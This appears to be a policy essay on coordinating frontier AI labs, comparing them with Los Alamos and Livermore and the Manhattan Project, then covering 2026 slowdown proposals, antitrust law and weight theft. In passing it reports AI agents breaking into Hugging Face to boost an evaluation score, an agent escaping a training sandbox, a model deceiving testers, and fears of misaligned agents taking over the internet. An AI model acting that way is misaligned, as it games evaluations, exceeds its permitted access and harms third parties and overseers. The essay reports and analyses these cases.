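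In *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, Hacker (1993), who was Livermore's own historian, calls this story partisan and incomplete, though not exactly wrong. He traces the laboratory to two projects that followed the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. In the first, the physicist Ernest Lawrence obtained a disused naval air station at Livermore for an enormous particle accelerator, which he hoped would produce material for bombs. In the second, young physicists from his Berkeley laboratory used the site to prepare a measuring experiment for a nuclear test in May 1951, and the experiment was a complete success.

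The accelerator lost much of its purpose after prospectors found large uranium deposits in the American West, but the buildings and the physicists remained. Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, had both come to support a second laboratory. They later testified that they did so partly because experienced people were ready to staff one. According to Hacker, the United States got a competitor to Los Alamos partly because it had a site and a team that needed new work.

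According to *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (Markoff, 2011), Livermore was nevertheless supposed to compete with Los Alamos and produce new ideas, and Lawrence assembled the group to design weapons radically different from those of the older laboratory.

### What the rivalry did to weapon design

For much of the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed for the contract to design each new bomb or warhead. Bartman (2023), writing for Los Alamos, repeats a Livermore scientist's joke from the late 1980s that the Soviets were "the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

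Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, two months after the second laboratory, Livermore, opened. Livermore's first nuclear tests failed, but in 1955 it shared responsibility for the warhead of a Navy cruise missile. In 1956 it took on an Army demolition charge and another Navy warhead, and in 1957 it won the warhead for Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. Within five years of Livermore's founding, the armed services could get ideas from two laboratories for almost any weapon they wanted.

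Competition for these contracts rewarded bold promises. In Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry*, a Livermore designer named Goodwin tells how Teller brought a meeting to a halt by offering a warhead between a tenth and a twentieth of the size that everyone else thought possible. A laboratory with no competitor could have made the same offer, but it would have had less to lose by sticking to a design it already knew.

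In her doctoral thesis on this system, *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis examines why two laboratories with almost identical missions developed different strategies. She attributes the difference to a combination of the military's demand for weapons, congressional support for competition, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and Livermore's position as the second laboratory. The rule against duplication may be the most useful part for anyone designing a consortium, because a laboratory that wanted work had to offer something different, so the government did not simply pay for the same research twice.

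According to the headline of Markoff's article, the Livermore scientists spurred the arms race. But if Francis is right that military demand and Congress determined much of what the laboratories did, the military and Congress were at least partly responsible. The Soviet Union was also building its own arsenal in the same years, and it set up a second weapons laboratory in 1955. Nobody can say how many of the American designs came from the rivalry between laboratories, because there is no way to observe what the United States would have done with only one. The rivalry probably increased the variety of designs and made ambitious proposals more common. Whether it increased the total number of weapons is much harder to establish, because the government decided how many to build.

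Defenders of the rivalry say it exposed mistakes. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its laboratories have to judge weapons from calculations, old test data and experiments without a nuclear explosion. This makes a second team that can independently repeat the calculations more valuable. The two laboratories now assess each other's warheads as part of the regular stockpile review, and Bartman reports that they collaborate more than they compete.

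The laboratories' reviews of each other's work have sometimes been wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists examined the Los Alamos design for the W88 warhead, concluded that it was unsafe and advised against building it. According to the Washington Monthly, they were mistaken, and Los Alamos felt insulted. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the laboratories, told the magazine that their antagonism still helps outsiders, and that he would ask people at Los Alamos to learn what is wrong with Livermore's giant fusion laser.

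One false alarm and one scholar's experience show that a competitor has the knowledge and the motive to criticise, but they cannot show that the rivalry made weapons safer overall. A competitor's motive can also produce unfair criticism, so someone without a stake in the result has to be able to judge the criticism.

### Parallel routes inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project shows that a single project can also keep different approaches alive. In 1942, nobody knew which method would produce enough material for a bomb. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs, and separating it from the rest was extremely difficult. The project's leaders decided to build plants for several methods before any had proved itself:

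- Electromagnetic separation, which Lawrence championed, used powerful magnets to pull the two forms of uranium apart.
- Gaseous diffusion forced a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter form passed slightly more easily.
- Nuclear reactors converted some of the uranium into plutonium, a different element that could also fuel a bomb.

The scientists behind these methods competed for money, materials and priority, but they all answered to the same leaders. That let General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, use their plants in sequence in 1945, when neither gaseous diffusion nor electromagnetic separation could do the whole job well by itself. A third plant enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and electromagnetic separation finished it. Separate companies would first have had to agree on who paid for each stage and who owned the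 result.

The project also benefited from keeping a minor approach going. In the summer of 1944, its scientists found that plutonium from reactors would set off the simplest type of bomb too early, which ruled out their main plan for using it. A small group at Los Alamos had been working on implosion, a different design that squeezes the plutonium with explosives. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within weeks, and the design worked a year later.

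The Manhattan Project achieved these successes with an almost unlimited wartime budget, and its leaders feared failure more than waste. A merged AI project with a fixed supply of chips would have to take computing power from its favourite method to support a second one, and its director might not want to. The Manhattan Project also had not absorbed all the relevant research. Its third uranium plant used a method that the physicist Philip Abelson had developed in a separate Navy programme. If the government had closed every effort outside the main project in 1942, that method might not have been available in 1944.

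### What carries over to AI labs

Sematech's members shared tools for making chips but not the chips themselves. For AI labs, the nearest equivalents to those tools are computing facilities, security measures and software for testing models. The Genesis Mission Consortium also leaves its members' main products out of its shared work. Evidence from the chip industry suggests that rivals can share such things and save money while competing as before. It is much less informative about pooling the methods for training frontier models, which are close to the product itself.

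Chipmakers seem to have kept much of what they saved on research as profit. An AI lab that no longer had to pay for duplicate safety tests might instead spend the money on a larger training run, especially if it thought its rivals would do the same.

The weapons laboratories are closer to AI labs in one respect, because they too worked on the dangerous product itself. But they had one customer and no shareholders. A laboratory that lost a contract usually had other government work to keep its staff employed, and its scientists could not get rich by finishing first. The University of California even ran both laboratories for half a century. Yet their rivalry was so bitter that one side joked that the other was the enemy. This supports Davidson and Hadshar's point that teams inside a merged project could go on racing.

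The government did control the laboratories' work. When President Eisenhower suspended nuclear testing in late 1958, both laboratories stopped their tests, and neither resumed until the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961. The laboratories could not turn to other customers, raise money from investors or test their weapons abroad. An AI lab has all these options, so a consortium would need legal power over training runs to get the same obedience that the government got through ownership and funding.

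## Whether rival labs have managed to slow down together

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders described two ways to coordinate the leading AI developers. Major governments could set up one project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit the yearly rate at which the most advanced AI improves, with a new organisation backing the agreement. No government has set up that project. But in the second half of 2026, the heads of several American labs said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, which gave them a chance to try the second option.

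By the end of November, no lab had publicly agreed with another to train or release models more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed parts of their own work, and the two were planning a body with Google to set common safety standards.

### From a staff petition to the chief executives

Calls for a slowdown grew louder after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

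On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. The statement did not commit any lab to slowing down. Some signatories wanted to go further. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI's technical staff, compared an explosion in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said the labs had to coordinate to survive.

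In early September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could pace its development, perhaps with several other labs, but that some might refuse. *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, by Ghaffary and Metz, also quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the labs had common safety standards.

Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. He gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan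 had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The kind of consent each step needs matters more than the order of the steps. A lab can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The second requires competitors to act together, and Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Because legislation takes time, he wanted companies to start on voluntary standards in parallel, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

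Altman replied the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman and Musk did not endorse the whole plan. Altman matched only the commitment to admit evaluators, which a lab can do alone, and Musk named no policy. None of the replies contained a date, a limit or an offer to delay a particular model.

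President Trump rejected the idea. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered, "whoever wins AI wins". The labs that most wanted government help with the second step were therefore unlikely to get it from his administration.

### A standards body and a White House accord

In July, Hassabis had proposed a mostly industry-funded American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, said that the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a regulator.

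The rival labs did not converge. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected publicly. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. This account comes from the technology news outlet The Information, which cited unnamed sources, and Li relays it in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) likewise describes labs that first wanted federal oversight and then turned to their own body.

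OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
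- accrediting independent auditors

The three companies had not decided whether the authority would also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. They had not settled the membership rules either. Li reports that they expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round, though a developer could be brought in later if one of its models crossed a capability threshold. They planned to start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

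This list does not include control over pace. The authority could slow the labs indirectly, because waiting for an outside test delays a model's release, but it would not set dates or limits for training. It would also lack FINRA's main strength, which is that American law obliges most brokers to join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. A lab that disliked the new authority's standards could apparently leave and keep selling its models. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry without solving the problem.

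Opponents also see a danger in who makes up the authority. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, the head of the Canadian company Cohere accuses the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

The closest the companies have come to an agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei has since written that the accord calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

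Meta and Nvidia joined the accord after their chief executives helped stop the executive order, which suggests they minded oversight less when it had no legal force. The accord does not ask anyone to slow down, and on the day of the signing Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. As Gan concludes, the accord's audits could lower the risk without slowing the race.

### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its five elements:

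- Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside the labs.
- A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before a lab could use it to develop a more advanced one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

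Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose a different kind of limit, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They argue that the labs should agree on this limit and relax it as safety methods and human abilities improve. At each threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before continuing. Because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

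They favour perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability. It is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a 10 percent chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a 20 percent chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Pachocki had suggested shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes. OpenAI has published its own scores.

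Perplexity is easy to calculate, and the results are hard to dispute when every lab uses the same text. But competing labs would need test passages that none of their models had seen in training, and a correction for the different units their models divide text into. Later training can also make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would push the labs to compete there. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which reduces this problem but makes the results easier to dispute.

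OpenAI's proposal to limit AI is so far an invitation to negotiate. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

Altman and Brockman also write in their post that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Two months after the accord, with the standards authority still in preparation, the earlier initiatives had evidently not given OpenAI basic information that a working consortium would give its members.

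### What the labs did alone

The labs have done considerably more on their own than together.

| Lab | Step | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in | Summer |
| Meta | Delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns | By mid-September |
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | September |
| OpenAI | Shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September |
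| Anthropic | Let six METR researchers work inside the company | From mid-October |
| Anthropic | Postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks | From November to January |
| Anthropic | Kept new frontier models out of capability research for their first 14 days | Announced 30 November |
| Anthropic | Put general releases of new frontier models on hold | Announced 30 November |

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes the access of researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It also reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems and wants to use the delay to address them. Anthropic also delayed the internal use of one advanced model and moved staff to safety and security work, with another 100 to follow, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic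 vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports the Muse delay, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports the news of GPT-6.1.

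OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems. Its September pause came after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training. A careful company might stop for repairs after such an incident even if it did not want to slow the industry. Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to pacing, because Amodei says no safety or security incident caused it and that he will extend it if he is dissatisfied with the company's progress by January.

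These steps have not yet slowed the flow of new models much. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. It had published the system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed in November, nine to thirteen weeks after Fable 5.1, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though that site is a weak source and may count versions of one model separately. Of the three companies, only OpenAI is known to have withdrawn a planned frontier release.

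However, release dates are a poor measure of a slowdown that began in September. Labs had probably trained most of the autumn's models before then, and Anthropic's postponed training run would affect releases only in 2027. Nobody can observe what the labs would have released without the summer's incidents. If AI research really was speeding up, as Amodei says, the labs could have shown some restraint even with an unchanged gap between releases.

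An index of capability would be better, but it moves too slowly to show within three months whether the labs have slowed down. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests, put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, against 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points every three months. If the labs had halved their pace on the day of Amodei's essay, the index would have been only 1.75 points lower by the end of November than if they had kept going at full pace. Two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points on one older model's score. The index also rises only when someone releases a better model, so a few releases more or less could easily hide a difference of 1.75 points.

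### Why they have not agreed

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Altman and Brockman also say the September pause had "a real competitive cost". If both labs had paused for the same period, neither would have lost ground to the other.

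At least one leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or stop for a time if its closest competitors did the same and others could verify it, according to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Such promises can work when two labs make them and can reliably check on each other, because neither can then race unnoticed while the other stops. They must either stop together or race together, and both prefer to stop. If they can't check, the condition in each promise is never met, and both labs keep racing even though they would like to pause.

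Verification is still weak. It is supposed to come from embedded evaluators, whose role Amodei compares to that of the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access. Full access is expensive and inconvenient, and the competition that makes verification necessary also gives the labs a reason to limit it, since they have intellectual property to protect.

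Evaluators could confirm fairly easily that a lab had not started a huge pre-training run, because such a run occupies a large share of its chips for months. They would find it harder to confirm that nobody was improving an existing model or testing ideas for the next one. A pause that covers only pre-training would let each lab keep doing this work, and the lab that did it best would come out of the pause ahead.

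Investors are another obstacle. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety with its commercial interests. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He argues that Anthropic's chief executive should not decide how fast the industry goes, even if the executive's concern is sincere. Competitors may share Karpf's suspicion, since a general slowdown hurts the leader least and would keep the other labs behind for as long as it lasted.

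Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on 30 November, the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a six-week delay. But the shares had been unstable during their first week of trading, and the rise may have had nothing to do with the announcement.

Some companies don't want a general slowdown. Zuckerberg implied in mid-September that the industry didn't need one, and cited Meta's own delay as an example of what a company can do by itself. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the labs and would lose from a long pause, called the warnings about AI irresponsible. Google's position is less clear. Hassabis supported Amodei's call, but Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said the same month that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Google kept releasing Gemini models. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI alone would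 leave both exposed to competition from Google.

The director of a merged project would not need proof that a domestic competitor had stopped, or the consent of a company that preferred to continue. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence that separate owners find it hard to pause together. They are weaker evidence that a merger would have brought a pause, because the government that would have controlled the project opposed pausing.

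### What antitrust law allows

Even willing labs might be breaking the law if they agreed to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is a promise by two manufacturers to produce less, which lets both charge more. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models for three months would look similar, though the motive would be different. Customers would have fewer products to choose from in that time, and the labs could go on charging for the old ones.

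A safety motive may not be enough to defend a joint pause under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society that had banned its members from competing on price argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was harmful, and left it to Congress to make exceptions. Labs that defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument. They might do better to present the pause as part of a safety standard, since courts usually weigh the benefits of industry standards against the harm to competition.

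Sharing safety findings is easier to defend. If one lab tells another how its model deceived its testers, both can build better products, and each still decides for itself when to release them. Congress has also encouraged some joint research. The American research ventures that Duso and colleagues studied registered under a law that requires courts to weigh their benefits and limits the damages they may owe. But shared findings can also reveal release plans. If a lab says its new model failed a test in March, other labs can infer that it probably won't release the model in April, and regular exchanges of this kind could help the labs coordinate their launches without an explicit agreement.

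A March 2026 Lawfare article argued that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages labs from working together on safety, whether or not a court would find against them. It presents a coordinated pause as the most acute case of the problem. A company's lawyers could advise against an agreement even if they expected to win in court, because an investigation or a long lawsuit would itself be costly.

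The government could remove much of this risk. Congress could exempt agreements on pace, or a regulator could order every lab to wait, so the labs would need no agreement. The Defense Production Act already lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. All three routes depend on officials who want a slower pace. In 2026 the labs and the White House were each partly waiting for the other. Amodei said that some coordination needed government support, and the White House told the labs to agree on standards first.

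A merger would raise the antitrust question once, when the labs combined. After that, pausing would be an ordinary decision inside one organisation.

### Making a slower pace compulsory

Amodei's proposed waiting period between finishing a model and using it for research is the most specific of the binding measures. In recursive self-improvement, each model helps to build the next, so the delay slows the whole cycle and gives people time to study a new model before it influences its successor. Anthropic's own rule sets the wait at 14 days and exempts safety research. The law would set it at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

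A fixed wait slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. If each generation takes twelve months to build, a three-month wait lengthens the cycle by a quarter, to fifteen months. If automated research cuts the building time to one month, the same wait quadruples the cycle to four months. The table shows the maximum number of successive generations that could be built in a year if each had to help build the next and building took no time.

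| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Anthropic's voluntary rule is therefore a very loose limit. Its main value may be that the company can find out whether such a rule works before a law imposes a longer one.

A compulsory wait would also treat competitors more evenly than a voluntary one. Suppose one lab finishes a model two months before its rival. If both must wait 90 days, the first lab still starts using its model two months earlier. If only the first lab waits, the rival starts a month before it. The labs would still race under a compulsory wait, but neither could gain by skipping it without breaking the law.

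The rule would be difficult to write. A lab could release a series of small improvements and claim that none was a new frontier model. It could also keep using its older models for research during the wait. The exemption for safety work could become a loophole, because an experiment that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable. An agency would need to know how the labs use their models internally, which they do not normally disclose, so this part of the law would depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

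Thresholds of the kind that OpenAI proposes, and that Amodei's fifth principle would make compulsory, limit capability directly. A lab could pass a threshold as soon as its safeguards were good enough, but not before. That gives labs a reason to invest in safety, whereas under a fixed wait they could just let the time run out. But somebody has to judge the safeguards, which is much harder than counting 90 days. The two measures could work together, with the wait giving assessors time to examine the evidence that a threshold requires.

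Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts the first two would have much force. He thinks a company such as xAI, Meta or Anthropic itself could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law but told the public little. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

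Other critics object to the whole approach, for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator a "single point of failure", arguing that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, and safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's proposed law would not stop the most dangerous advances.

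Each of these laws would leave the labs under separate ownership, with a public authority deciding when they could proceed. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may make such legislation more likely. But Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

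## Leaks and the lead over China

Many American officials and executives think the United States can slow down only as far as its lead over China allows, and leaks shorten that lead. Suppose an American lab is eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor and plans to spend three of those months on safety tests. If Chinese agents copy the weights of the lab's newest model, the competitor could soon be running an equally good one, and the lab's managers may decide they no longer have three months to spare. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, a shorter lead makes the winner less safe.

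A theft rarely wipes out a lead. Someone who steals weights still needs advanced chips to run the model at scale, and learns only part of what is needed to train the next one. A stolen training method is less useful at first but can speed up the development of every later model. Forethought also considers the extreme case in which theft is so easy that no lead can last. The United States would then have less reason to race, but dangerous models would spread to anyone who wanted them.

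Know-how leaks from a lab mainly through contact with other labs, theft, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Consortia and mergers affect each of these differently.

### What labs learn from each other

American labs learn a great deal from one another by hiring each other's staff. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new superintelligence lab, and Sam Altman said it had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the new lab's chief scientist. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so researchers can take their experience to another lab, but not their old lab's files. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying secrets about its Grok models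 before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it also sued OpenAI, which denied wanting other labs' secrets.

A consortium would probably increase this exchange. Sematech borrowed more than half of its technical staff from its members, and people who return from such a project bring back what they learned about their competitors. Joint work also helps managers find people they would like to hire. Members could limit the effect by sharing only safety research and keeping the people who work on it away from the teams that train new models.

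This reduces the leading lab's advantage over its domestic competitors. It doesn't help China directly, but it puts each secret in more places. If three labs know the same training method, a spy can steal it from the lab that guards it least carefully.

A merger would end hiring between domestic frontier labs by leaving only one. But a single employee might then have access to the best methods of all the former labs, and anyone who wanted to keep doing frontier research elsewhere would have to go abroad. Researchers who return to China from the United States are already one source of Chinese capability, as *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out. A merged project could restrict each team to what it needs to know, but it would then lose some of the cooperation that was meant to make it faster.

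### One target or three

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly working with Chinese technology companies, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, but he did not take model weights. The best-known leaks of weights came from outsiders to whom developers had given access. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model and someone posted it online. In early 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. A consortium whose members gave copies of their models to each other or to government laboratories could face similar leaks. These cases are weak evidence of how often intelligence services succeed, because a competent service would try to keep its thefts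 secret.

In the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post, the critic used a calculation to argue that several labs are harder to protect than one. If a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing from a merged project, and three separate labs each face the same risk, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. The critic accepted that the thief would have to divide its effort among three targets and might want each one less, so the risk per lab could fall to 33 percent. The chance of at least one successful theft would still be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent.

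To be as safe as the single project, each of the three labs would have to reduce its risk much further. If p is each lab's risk, (1 − p)³ must be at least 0.5, so p can be no more than about 20.6 percent. The limit falls as the number of labs rises.

| Number of separate labs | Highest risk per lab that matches one project at 50% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29.3% |
| 3 | 20.6% |
| 5 | 12.9% |

The critic made up the 50 and 33 percent, and the result depends on treating the attempts as independent. Real labs buy the same chips, rent from the same cloud companies and use much of the same software. A flaw in any of these could let a thief into all three. In the table below, each lab still faces a total risk of 33 percent, but part of it comes from a shared weakness that exposes every lab at once.

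| Risk from a shared weakness | Chance that at least one lab loses its weights | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 4% |
| 10% | 63% | 12% |
| 20% | 53% | 20% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% |

Once the shared weakness accounts for about 22 of the 33 points, three labs are no more likely than the merged project to suffer a theft. This favors separate labs if one stolen model does nearly as much damage as three, but a thief who robs all three can also combine their methods. A consortium that put its members' work on one shared computing platform would move down the table, because thieves would have fewer separate ways in but could take more each time.

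Separate labs are also less safe if a thief who fails at one learns something useful for the next. If the chance of success rises from 33 percent at the first lab to 40 percent at the second and 47 percent at the third, the chance of at least one theft is 79 percent.

The critic also expected labs to differ in how much they invest in security. Suppose three labs face theft risks of 10, 20 and 60 percent. The chance of at least one theft is then 71 percent. Making the best lab completely secure would lower this only to 68 percent, while cutting the worst lab's risk to 20 percent would lower it to 42 percent. A consortium could therefore reduce the overall risk a lot by setting a minimum standard that its least secure member had to meet, even if the standard changed nothing at the other labs.

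How much a theft matters depends on which lab it hits. The critic assumed that the labs' models were about equally capable, and admitted that this was a bad assumption. If the leading American lab is seven months ahead of China and the weakest is one month ahead, China gains seven months by stealing the leader's model but only one by stealing the weakest lab's. But American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a theft from the third-placed lab could eliminate much of the American lead.

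### Why a merged project might be easier to rob

Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project would probably have better security than several, but they doubt that it would suffer fewer thefts. One of their reasons is that it might be larger. In their example, a government that wants to beat China replaces three labs of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000. If each employee with access to the weights had a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing them to a foreign government, the chance of at least one leak would be 14 percent with 300 such employees and 39 percent with 1,000. More buildings and equipment would add to the risk. Another commenter replied that a fair comparison would hold total resources constant, in which case one project would need to check only one set of software. The project could also keep most of its 1,000 employees away from the weights, as a well-run secret programme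 would.

Their other reason is that a merger could provoke stronger attacks. Putting all its resources into one project would show that the United States considered AGI decisive, and China might then make stealing the project's weights a top priority. In the critic's example, the single project would lose its whole advantage if this extra effort raised the risk of theft from 50 to 70 percent. The attacks might also start earlier, before the project had finished its defences. A commenter pointed out that an early theft would do less harm, because the models would be weaker and might not yet help much with AI research. One of the two authors replied that strong security might not be ready before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

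The commenters also disputed whether a merger would change the motive to steal models. One thought that equally capable models are equally worth stealing, whoever owns them, so a merged project with better security would be safer at every level of capability. The authors thought that government ownership would itself matter, because it would be a sign that the United States was trying to dominate. If they are right, a merger would still help against criminals, terrorists and smaller states, which have limited resources, but might not help against China. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from getting them.

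### How secure the labs are

The research institute RAND published a scale in 2024 that describes security by the kind of attacker a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
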